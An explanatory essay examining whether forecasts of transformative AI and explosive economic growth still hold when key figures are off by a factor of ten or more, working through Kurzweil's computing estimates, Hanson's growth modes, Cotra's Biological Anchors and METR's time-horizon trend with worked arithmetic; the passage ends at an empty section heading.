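# When a Forecast of Dramatic Change Survives a Tenfold Error in Its Numbers

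## The argument and the terms it uses

Forecasters who predict a dramatic change sometimes claim that their prediction would hold even if a key number were wrong by a factor of ten, or a thousand. Such claims are common in forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) and of the economic growth that AI might bring. The same reasoning applies equally well to forecasts of population or oil reserves.

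*Information Technology Symposium* (2000), a discussion printed in the magazine Partisan Review, contains a clear early example of the argument. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects machines to match the human brain, had estimated the brain's complexity. The critic Edward Rothstein objected that the brain might be "many orders of magnitude more intricate than you think", and that the machines might therefore take longer to arrive. Kurzweil thought his estimate reasonable, but said an error would hardly matter, because being wrong by a factor of a thousand would delay the machines by nine years, and by a factor of a billion, twenty-six years.

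### The argument in premises

With the subject matter taken out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A forecast gives an estimate of some quantity.
2. The forecast's conclusion requires only that the quantity reach a certain value, the threshold.
3. The estimate exceeds the threshold by some factor, the margin.
4. So if the estimate is too high by a factor smaller than the margin, the true value still lies above the threshold, and the conclusion stands.

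The margin M is the estimate E divided by the threshold T. If the true value is E/k, it reaches the threshold exactly when k is no larger than M. For example, an estimate of 500 with a threshold of 20 has a margin of 25. The true value would still be above the threshold, at 50, if the estimate were ten times too high, but would fall below it, to just under 17, if the estimate were thirty times too high.

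An error in the threshold can reduce the margin in the same way. Kurzweil's exchange with Rothstein was about this kind of error. If the brain is a thousand times more complex than Kurzweil supposed, computers will need a thousand times more power than he estimated to match it. That is as bad for the forecast as finding that today's computers are a thousand times weaker than he thought.

The arithmetic is undisputed, but people disagree about whether the conclusion requires only that the threshold be reached, and about what justifies assuming that the error is smaller than the margin.

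Kurzweil's defence relies on growth. A quantity that keeps doubling eventually makes up any fixed shortfall, so a wrong starting figure only delays the crossing. The economist Robin Hanson's forecast could instead be defended by its size. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he reasoned from the agricultural and industrial revolutions that another such transition would make the economy grow 60 to 250 times faster, and a tenth of that would still be 6 to 25 times today's rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, doubts that economic growth is the right quantity to watch. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argued that people could lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI years before the world economy speeds up. If so, the change could be just as grave even if a growth forecast were badly wrong.

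The opposing view is that a very large error discredits the forecast that contains it. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, argues this about a well-known AI forecast. It argues that people who do not understand a subject cannot produce good numbers about it, and that one absurd figure is a reason to suspect all the others. On this view premise 4 is true but useless, because nobody can say that the error is smaller than the margin.

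### Whether, when and how large

A forecast of change usually contains three conclusions: that the change will come, when it will come, and how large it will be. Each can tolerate a different amount of error, and people who say that a forecast "survives" a tenfold error often mean only that the change will still come.

Suppose someone puts the plug in a 190-litre bath, turns on the tap and goes out. They reckon that the tap delivers 10 litres a minute, and half a litre a minute leaks past the plug. The bath should therefore gain 9.5 litres a minute and be full after 20 minutes. To overflow eventually, it only needs the tap to deliver more than the leak removes, so the threshold is half a litre a minute. The estimated flow is 20 times the threshold, which gives a margin of 20.

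Suppose the tap actually delivers 1 litre a minute, a tenfold error. The bath still overflows, but only after 380 minutes, more than six hours. Someone who comes home after half an hour expecting 95 litres of water on the floor finds it dry. The forecast that the bath would overflow was still correct, but the forecasts of when it would overflow and how much water there would be were badly wrong. Had the tap been twenty-five times slower than expected, water would have leaked out faster than it came in, and the bath would never have filled.

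Kurzweil's twenty-six years are likewise a small correction to the claim that machines will some day match the brain, but a very large one to the claim that they will do so within thirty years. Rothstein had doubted both the timing and the achievement, so the reply answered only part of his objection.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, the forecast that the LessWrong essay attacks, estimated when AI developers would have enough computing power to build a system as capable as a person. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander found that her account of what would drive progress had held up well, but that her central date, in the 2050s, now looked about twenty years too late. She had set one growth rate far too low.

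People can also agree about the size of a change and disagree about when it will arrive. The economist Charles Jones expects AI to be "the most transformative technology of the modern era". He also expects it to add only modestly to economic growth for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). A forecaster who predicts an economic explosion in the 2030s would agree with Jones about the importance of the technology, but not about when it will greatly raise growth.

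### Growth rates, doubling times and kinds of error

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and two orders of magnitude are a factor of a hundred. A Fermi estimate is a rough figure obtained by multiplying several guessed factors, and it is customarily considered decent if it falls within one order of magnitude of the truth. Allowing for a tenfold error therefore means allowing for about the worst result that a competent rough guess should produce.

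Many of the quantities in these forecasts grow by a roughly constant percentage each year. That percentage is the growth rate. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at that rate, and it stays the same however large the quantity becomes. Steady growth follows the formula

x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/d)

where x₀ is the quantity at the start, t is the time that has passed and d is the doubling time. After one doubling time the exponent is 1 and the quantity has doubled; after three it is 3 and the quantity has grown eightfold. To get the doubling time from a yearly growth rate r, written as a fraction, use d = ln 2 / ln(1 + r). At low rates it is enough to divide 70 by the percentage.

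| Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.34 |
| 7% | 10.2 years | 1.97 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

The world economy now grows at about 3% a year. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, 2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this with Japan after the Second World War, which grew at about 7% a year and doubled its economy at least once a decade. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson reserved the term "explosive growth" for more than 30% a year across the whole world, an unprecedented rate. Hanson's scenario is faster still. He wrote that if the next transition were as gradual as the industrial revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign.

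Because growth compounds, the effect of a tenfold error depends on which number is wrong. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 30% a year while the other grows at 3%, the first will be about ten times as large as the second after a decade and about a hundred times as large after two.

A forecaster can make three kinds of error with the formula. A level error is a mistake about how large the quantity is now, or how large it must become. A rate error is a mistake about how fast it grows, and therefore about d. A shape error is a mistake about the formula itself, such as assuming that growth will not level off when it will.

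Barak's essay gives an example of a disagreement about level alone. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Requiring success 80% of the time lowers the figure to 26 minutes, about a fifth as long. But METR found that time horizons double around every seven months, and this rate is much the same under either standard. Barak concluded that the level was more doubtful than the rate, at least until AI begins to automate its own development.

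### What "transformative" means

"Dramatic" is too vague a threshold to measure a margin against. Writers on AI usually say "transformative" instead, and most trace the word to Holden Karnofsky's 2016 post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. EA Forum's *Transformative development* applies the same standard to developments of any kind.

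Karnofsky admitted that this left much to judgement, so he added a more detailed version. AI would probably qualify if it could do any one of the following:

- carry out, without human help, all the work of the scientists who develop a technology that then drives such a transition;
- do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people;
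- itself be the main driver of the transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The argument does not require a machine with a human-like mind or even a broad range of abilities. Karnofsky wanted a term that would cover a system with enormous effects in a few fields and no competence elsewhere.

Readers nevertheless took the phrase to mean something much smaller. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), blamed this on popular talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". To correct the impression, he charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The rise after the first industrial revolution was much larger than any other change in the record, including those during the Black Death, the two world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

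Others have turned the comparison into a growth rate, with widely differing results. Cotra used "transformative" for AI that makes the world economy grow by 20 to 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) sets a much lower threshold, based on the second and third industrial revolutions, which Muehlhauser had set aside as too small to count. It puts the growth of world output per person at 0.54% a year before the second, 1.20% after it and 2.50% after the third. Growth roughly doubled each time, so the paper's scenario for an AI revolution multiplies economic growth by about 2.3.

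How large an error a forecast can survive depends on which of these thresholds is used. A prediction that the world economy will grow by 30% a year has a margin of 1 against a threshold of 30%, which leaves no room for error. Against a threshold of about 7%, or 2.3 times today's rate, its margin is a little over 4. The prediction can't survive a tenfold error under either threshold, because a tenth of 30% is 3%, the rate at which the world economy already grows.

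Other definitions describe what the machines can do and leave out growth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) requires that unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than people. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* (2025), borrowed a description from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of a "country of geniuses in a data center", with millions of systems at the level of the brightest human minds and 10 to 100 times as fast. A forecast that uses a definition of this kind can come true while growth stays low. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, the sceptic Matt Clancy readily agreed that AI as his opponent described it would be transformative.

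The loosest uses come from consultancies and governments, which call AI transformative for what it is already doing. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Ross Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) tried to organise the uses. They took them to share the idea of a change that no motivated group could in practice undo, and they distinguished three levels of such change. Nuclear weapons permanently changed one domain, war and international relations. Electricity changed the whole economy. Only the agricultural and industrial revolutions changed the nature of civilisation. A forecast of change on the scale of electricity can survive a much larger error in its numbers than a forecast of change on the scale of the industrial revolution, but it is also a much weaker claim.

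## On an exponential trend, a wrong starting figure costs only a few years

The arithmetic behind Kurzweil's reply to Rothstein applies to any quantity that doubles at a steady pace. It supports the most modest form of the argument, in which the change still happens, but later than forecast.

### Turning an error into a delay

The growth formula x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/d) gives the date at which a quantity reaches a threshold T. Setting x(t) equal to T and solving for t gives

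t = d × log₂(T/x₀)

where log₂ of a number is how many doublings it takes to get there from 1. Suppose the starting figure was too high by a factor k, so that the true start is x₀/k. The date becomes

t = d × log₂(kT/x₀) = d × log₂(T/x₀) + d × log₂(k)

The last term is the delay, which equals the number of doublings in the error multiplied by the doubling time. A threshold k times higher than the forecaster thought has the same effect, because k multiplies T in the formula in both cases. If the starting figure was k times too low, the date comes earlier by the same amount.

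The delay doesn't depend on T or x₀, so a tenfold error delays the crossing by the same amount whether the forecaster expected it next year or next century. The doubling time, however, has a large effect on the delay.

| Size of error (k) | Doublings needed | Delay if doubling takes 7 months | Delay if it takes 2 years | Delay at 3% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.9 years | 6.6 years | 78 years |
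| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.8 years | 19.9 years | 234 years |
| 1,000,000,000 | 29.9 | 17.4 years | 59.8 years | 701 years |

A tenfold error in the starting figure shifts a forecast by only a few years if the quantity doubles in months. In an economy growing at 3% a year, the same error shifts it by about 78 years.

The rule also assumes that growth continues at the same rate while the quantity makes up the shortfall. If the starting figure is a billion times too high, the quantity must double thirty more times than the forecaster planned for. If growth levels off before then, the quantity never reaches the threshold.

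### Kurzweil's ten months

In the *Information Technology Symposium*, Kurzweil gave a delay of nine years for a thousandfold error, seventeen for a millionfold error and twenty-six for a billionfold error. Those errors take about ten, twenty and thirty doublings to make up. Allowing for rounding to whole years, all three delays fit a single doubling time between 10.2 and 10.5 months.

To explain why he expected computing to improve so fast, Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculating machines and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But he counted chips as the fifth technology in a series,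 each of which had taken over when the previous one reached its limits, and he expected a sixth.

Chips have improved more slowly than that. In Windows on Theory, Barak puts Moore's law at about 40% a year, or a doubling in just over two years. At that pace, a thousandfold error shifts the forecast date by about twenty years and a billionfold error by about sixty. From 2000 to 2026, growth of 40% a year multiplies computing power by about 6,300, far less than a billion.

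The computing power used to train AI has grown much faster than chips have improved. Barak cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that it doubles every six months. At that rate, a thousandfold error shifts a forecast by only five years. Much of the extra growth comes from developers buying more chips. Barak warns that exponential growth in such inputs becomes exponentially harder to sustain and "quickly becomes impossible", though he saw no sign of a slowdown in 2025. Kurzweil's figure of nine years was therefore too short for someone waiting for chips to improve, and too long for a developer whose budget grows as quickly as AI budgets have.

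The calculation also covers only complexity that more computing power can overcome. If the obstacle is that nobody understands how the brain works, faster computers do not remove it. Kurzweil answered this objection separately, saying that researchers had recreated biological neurons realistically enough to show that their models were "reasonably accurate".

### Bounding a date without pinpointing it

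Cotra's *Biological Anchors* also compared computers with the brain, and critics found many of its numbers arbitrary. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still thought the report useful.

Karnofsky conceded that developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error on a huge scale, as Cotra's report assumes. He also conceded that the report treats computing power as the only serious obstacle, when data, training environments and new ideas probably matter too. Climate models are meant to include every major factor that affects the temperature, so they produce a best guess. Cotra's report leaves out known factors, so it can't give the most likely year.

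Karnofsky thought Cotra's estimates could still set limits on the date. Her estimates of the computing power needed differ enormously, but computing power was growing fast enough that the differences moved the date by only decades. If growth continued at the rates she estimated, developers in 2060 could afford to train systems ten times the size of a human brain, on tasks that need massive amounts of computation for a single attempt. Karnofsky described this as "swimming in compute". By 2100 they could afford as many computations as all the animals in history have performed, enough to rerun natural selection. Even the highest of Cotra's requirements would therefore be met within the century. Researchers would also have forty or eighty years to solve the other problems.

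He attached probabilities to three dates, and said how far someone could differ from him before he had trouble seeing why.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found understandable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% |

Karnofsky based his figures on his sense of surprise. He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, and he usually translates mild surprise into a probability of 60 to 65%. He lowered this to 50% because he thought the burden of proof lay on people who predict something so large.

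The limits allow for the twenty-year error in Cotra's central date, since they always included a date in the 2030s. They were also precise enough for Karnofsky to decide how seriously to take the possibility that this is the most important century. The doubling arithmetic covers errors about how much computing power is needed, but the claim that transformative AI will follow once that computing power is available rests on Karnofsky's judgement that forty years is a long time and that companies will have strong incentives.

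### METR's tenfold error

The best-known recent version of the argument concerns time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, wanted one scale for comparing very weak AI systems with very strong ones. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in programming and machine learning. One of the shortest, identifying which of four file names belongs to a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours.

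To find out how long each task takes, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them and used the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps a few very slow people from dominating the result. David Rein, who co-wrote the paper, explained in the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* why METR measured tasks by time. AI systems could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems and still fail at everyday chores, so METR wanted a measure that set expertise aside and came closer to the number of steps in a task.

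The researchers then had each AI system attempt each task about eight times, and fitted a curve to its results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The number β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the system's time horizon.

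GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the time horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend's growth rate than in its level. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI. A test that happens to contain easy ones overstates every system's ability, which raises the whole trend line without making it steeper. In the post accompanying its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR concluded that a tenfold error in its measurements would change arrival times by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each.

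Going from o3's time horizon of 110 minutes to a month of work, or 167 hours, takes 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, AI would be able to do month-long tasks at the end of 2028. If o3's true time horizon was only 11 minutes, the date would move to late 2030.

### The same sum with the 2026 figures

The long-run rate has held up. METR (2026) remeasured recent systems on a larger set of tasks, kept its old results for the earliest ones, and got a doubling time of 196 days, the same as with the old tasks. Growth since 2024 looks faster. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that the doubling time had possibly fallen to four months in 2024, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives four months. The analysis *METR Time Horizons* reported that time horizons were growing about tenfold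 a year in early 2026, compared with threefold a year before 2024, and forecast that this pace would slow in 2026 or 2027.

| Doubling time | Source | Delay from a tenfold error |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Kwa and colleagues, systems of 2019 to 2025 | 1.9 years |
| 196 days | METR, larger set of tasks | 1.8 years |
| 4 months | Newsroom America | 1.1 years |
| 3.6 months | *METR Time Horizons* | 1 year |

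The level has become much harder to measure. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had guessed that the best system would reach 24 hours by the end of the year; by early March she thought that guess was much too low. The top of the interval is more than twelve times the bottom, but that is only 3.6 doublings, or just under two years of growth at the long-run rate and fifteen months at the faster one.

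The tests are running out of hard tasks. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evidence that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

### Which objections change the level, and which the rate

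Barak's essay helps sort the objections into those about the level and those about the rate. On METR's chart, the level is the height of the line, which Barak calls the intercept, and the rate is its slope. He lists several things that might shift the height, including the success rate that the test requires, the type of task, and the difference between tidy test problems and untidy real ones. Other factors might change the slope or bend the line. Some would slow progress, namely inputs that can't keep growing exponentially, a need for new data from experiments, and work in the physical world. Others would speed it up, above all AI that helps to build better AI.

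The delay rule applies only to an error that multiplies every system's time horizon by the same factor, because that moves the line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows as tasks get longer, or as the years pass, changes the slope.

#### Unrealistic tasks

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objected that METR's tasks barely resemble real work. Software scores every answer, no other people or agents are involved, and a single mistake rarely does much harm. On the messier half of the tasks, no system succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thought METR should have made this its main result.

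Messiness seems to affect the level of AI performance more than its rate of improvement. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that AI systems did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. Barak was sure that real work imposes a "messiness tax" on AI systems and suspected that the tax is a constant fraction, but he called this an open question because field experiments were few and their results mixed.

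Differences between kinds of work also translate into delays. METR found exponential trends in other fields at different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If time horizons in a field were a thousand times shorter than in software but also doubled every seven months, that field would be about six years behind.

#### The people who timed the tasks

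Witkin's more serious criticism concerns the human times. METR used about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people its staff knew. It paid them by the hour, and although it added bonuses for speed, most had little reason to hurry. When METR compared such contractors with engineers who maintained the code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. If METR should have used the engineers' times, its time horizons are too long by that factor. An eighteenfold error is 4.2 doublings, which would delay the forecast by about two years and four months.

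Witkin had heard this reply and rejected it because he thought the errors were larger for longer tasks. Very short tasks take about the same time whoever does them, whereas an expert might finish a "long" task in a fraction of the recorded time. Correcting the recorded times would shorten the long tasks most and flatten the line.

Suppose METR times one-minute tasks correctly but overstates eight-hour tasks tenfold, so that they really take 48 minutes. On METR's chart, the time horizon grows from one minute to eight hours in 8.9 doublings, or 62 months at seven months per doubling. The true time horizon reaches only 48 minutes in those 62 months, which is 5.6 doublings. The true doubling time is therefore about eleven months, and a further tenfold error shifts the forecast by three years instead of two.

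There is also evidence of errors in the opposite direction. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin cites this as proof that the times are inflated, but it inflates the times for short tasks most, so correcting it would make the trend line steeper. METR found a doubling time of under three months on a separate set of programming problems, whose estimated times left out getting to know the code, and suspects that the omission is part of the reason.

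Witkin also pointed out that METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included that uncertainty. A systematic error as large as the differences between people shifted the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. There was no data to test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the hard tasks are longer than METR recorded, and time horizons have been growing faster than it reported.

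The choice of curve also affects the level more than the growth rate. METR (2026) estimated that its mix of tasks could make a time horizon too high or too low by a factor of two, and that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% time horizons by up to 35%.

#### Whether a doubling always means the same thing

The delay rule assumes that each doubling takes as long as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

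This affects the history of the trend more than the calculations for current systems. Outside the flat stretch, difficulty rose almost as steadily as METR assumed. If Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours is ten times too high, the true figure is 72 minutes, which is still above that stretch. If it is a hundred times too high, the true figure is about 7 minutes, which is inside the stretch, where doublings come more easily, so the delay would be shorter than the rule predicts.

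Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, went further and denied that AI capability has any good scale. On a thermometer, one degree more is always the same amount hotter. No measure of AI works this way, so in his view nobody can tell whether AI is "improving exponentially". This is a strong objection to calling a doubled time horizon a doubling of ability, but a weaker one to forecasting that AI will do month-long software tasks by a certain date. That forecast requires only that the trend continue and that a month on the test mean roughly a month of work.

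#### Real work at AI companies

The best evidence on that last condition comes from AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside these companies. He estimated that length at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long.

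A gap of that size equals about five doublings, or three years at one doubling every seven months. Naam accepted this arithmetic and noted that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings, but he objected that the gap is growing. By his account, OpenAI's 80% figure rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts had predicted. If that continues, the forecasts have the growth rate wrong.

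In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. METR's formula, applied to these numbers with each band at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, well within the range of METR's estimates. But the 80% time horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October.

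This calculation is rough because the 80% figures are extrapolated far below the task lengths that OpenAI reported, and because the tasks changed from month to month as researchers chose what to delegate. But it suggests how both accounts could be right. Agents at OpenAI became much more likely to finish long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. On METR's test, the 50% and 80% time horizons had doubled at almost the same pace, so requiring more reliability shortened the horizon but barely changed its growth rate. If the 50% horizon is now growing faster than the 80% horizon in real work, a forecast about jobs that tolerate frequent failure could stay on schedule while one about jobs that need reliability falls further behind each year.

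Some kinds of work do not yet have a starting figure to correct. For its November update, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. Developers have improved AI fastest where a computer can check the answer, and training a system to choose a good research direction is harder. Until some system succeeds at such work, nobody can say how many doublings away it is.

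## Some growth forecasts are so high that a tenth of them would still be dramatic

If AI systems' time horizons are really a tenth of what METR measured, a few years of steady growth in those horizons would make up the difference. But if a forecast overestimates the economy's growth rate, the economy falls further behind the forecast every year. A growth forecast can therefore survive a tenfold error only if a tenth of the predicted growth would still be dramatic. Very few forecasts of economic growth are that high, and Robin Hanson's is the best known.

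### An economy that doubles in weeks or months

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson divided history into eras of steady growth. Over about two million years of hunting and gathering, the human population rose from roughly 10,000 to 4 million, doubling about every quarter of a million years. Once people took up farming, the population doubled about every 900 years. World output now doubles about every 15 years. By Hanson's count, farming populations grew about 250 times as fast as hunting ones, and the industrial economy grows about 60 times as fast as the farming one.

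Hanson suggested that a third speed-up might resemble these two. He estimated its date by counting doublings. The hunting economy doubled nine times before farming replaced it, the farming economy doubled seven times, and the industrial economy had already doubled ten times, so a new era might be overdue. Animal brains had doubled in size sixteen times before humans appeared. If the industrial era also lasts sixteen doublings, it will end around 2075.

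Hanson expected the change to come from machines that can do most mental work as well as people, most likely computer copies of human brains. He argued that these machines would cause very fast growth however slowly engineers developed them. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Farming, mining, energy and transport, by contrast, each make up a small part of a rich economy, so even a very large improvement in one of them raises total output only a little.

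Hanson wrote that the economy would then double in "somewhere from a week to a month". His own figures give a slower range:

- 15 years ÷ 60 = 3 months
- 15 years ÷ 250 = 22 days, or about three weeks

To double in a month, the economy would have to grow 180 times faster than it does now, and to double in a week, almost 800 times faster. The published range is therefore about three times too fast at both ends. It would nearly fit if the economy now doubled every 6.3 years, which gives doubling times of 9 to 38 days. The 6.3-year figure appears in Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) and may explain the discrepancy.

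That paper also shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of formula. Hanson fitted two formulas to estimates of world output over the past two million years. The first adds up several economies, each growing at its own steady rate. The second allows an old economy and a new one to support or replace each other, so that a transition can be sudden or slow. They fitted the record almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, but gave very different doubling times for the next era. The first formula gave 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which past speed-up repeats. The second, which Hanson preferred, gave 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

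The simple sum's lowest forecast comes from splitting the industrial revolution into two smaller speed-ups, one of about fifteenfold and one of about fourfold. If the next speed-up is only fourfold, the economy will double every four years, or grow by 19% a year. If that growth rate is ten times too high, the economy will double every forty years, which is slower than today.

Hanson's estimates of the next doubling time have differed by much more than a factor of ten, since four years is about 160 times as long as 1.3 weeks. His 1998 mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, put it between one month and four years. The abstract of a later version of the paper described a doubling time "measured in days, not years". More recently he has settled on a figure close to his own arithmetic. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting a transition within the next few centuries, after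 which the economy may double "every few months or faster". The three-month figure is the safest one to test, because it follows from the smaller of the two speed-ups he relies on.

### Factories that make factories

In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, Hanson also made an argument that does not depend on prehistory. He observed that a typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. If factories could make everything needed to build and run factories, the economy could double every few months with today's technology. They can't, because factories need workers, and human populations take decades to double. If factories could also make AI workers as capable as people, human population growth would no longer hold the economy back. Hanson accepted that energy or raw materials might eventually limit growth, but he thought the economy could expand a great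 deal first.

When GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, he predicted human-level AI in about 2150. His predicted growth rate is conditional on that technology arriving, so an error in the date would not change it.

Economists can check the factory argument's starting figure. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* compared the value of the physical capital in American manufacturing with the value the sector produced in 2022. The capital was worth about twice as much, so manufacturing would need about two years to reproduce itself. If Hanson's "few months" means three, his premise was about eight times too optimistic. Doubling every two years is still growth of 41% a year, so this forecast of explosive growth survives a nearly tenfold error in one of its inputs.

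Forethought then adjusted its two-year estimate. New factories take time to build, and human labour makes up roughly half the cost of producing capital, but robots could work day and night, and AI managers might make factories two to four times more productive. It settled on a year or less. A separate calculation assumed a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Adding the cost of building new factories for the robots to work in, and of building them quickly, raised the answer to between one and two years. Savings from replacing human engineers and managers then brought it down again. Overall, Forethought thought the first doublings would probably take a few years at most and were unlikely to take only months.

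If a forecast has robots doubling in number every year and that is ten times too fast, they would double every ten years, which is about 7% growth a year. That matches post-war Japan but is well short of explosive growth. On this evidence, the factory argument has a smaller margin for error than the historical one.

Forethought also expected robots to become cheaper as companies built more of them. Suppose that every three doublings halve the doubling time, as would happen if robots followed the learning curve of the whole economy. Starting from a doubling time D, the acceleration then takes

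3D + 3D/2 + 3D/4 + … = 6D

That is six years if the first doubling takes one year, and sixty if it takes ten. In the slower case, annual growth would pass 30% after 45 years. Under this assumption, a tenfold error delays explosive growth by decades but doesn't prevent it, much as a wrong starting figure delayed Kurzweil's machines. The calculation ignores limits on land and materials, and it counts only robots, which are one part of an economy.

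### Cutting the forecasts by ten

If Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every three months is ten times too fast, the economy would double every 30 months. It would grow about 32% a year and be sixteen times larger after a decade. At the fast end of his forecast, the economy doubles every three weeks. If that is also ten times too fast, it would double about every seven months and more than triple every year.

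Making the doubling time ten times longer lowers a growth forecast more than dividing the annual growth rate by ten. An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year, or by 1,500%. A tenth of that rate is 150%, while doubling every thirty months gives about 32% a year. For slower growth, the two methods give nearly the same answer.

The slower end of Hanson's range, a doubling every three months, only just passes the test. At 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, an economy doubles every 2.6 years. That is 10.6 times as long as three months, so the forecast could be too fast by a factor of 10.6 and still reach the threshold. This margin depends on Hanson's figure of 15 years for the present doubling time. At today's world growth of about 3%, output takes 23 years to double. Sixty times faster is a doubling every 4.7 months, and a tenfold error stretches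 it to 3.9 years, or 19% growth a year. This is below the threshold, but output would still multiply by about six in a decade, and no large economy has ever grown that fast. A hundredfold error would leave growth no higher than it is now.

Unlike Hanson's forecast, a forecast of 30% growth a year would not be dramatic if divided by ten, because a tenth of it is today's rate of 3%. Over ten years, output would then grow by about a third instead of nearly fourteenfold.

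Someone defending the 30% forecast could apply the error only to the growth that AI adds. Today's 3% growth would continue, and AI would add 2.7 points instead of 27. At 5.7% growth, the economy would be 1.74 times as large after ten years. People would notice the difference, but they wouldn't compare it to the industrial revolution based on that growth rate alone.

### How forecasters arrive at 30%

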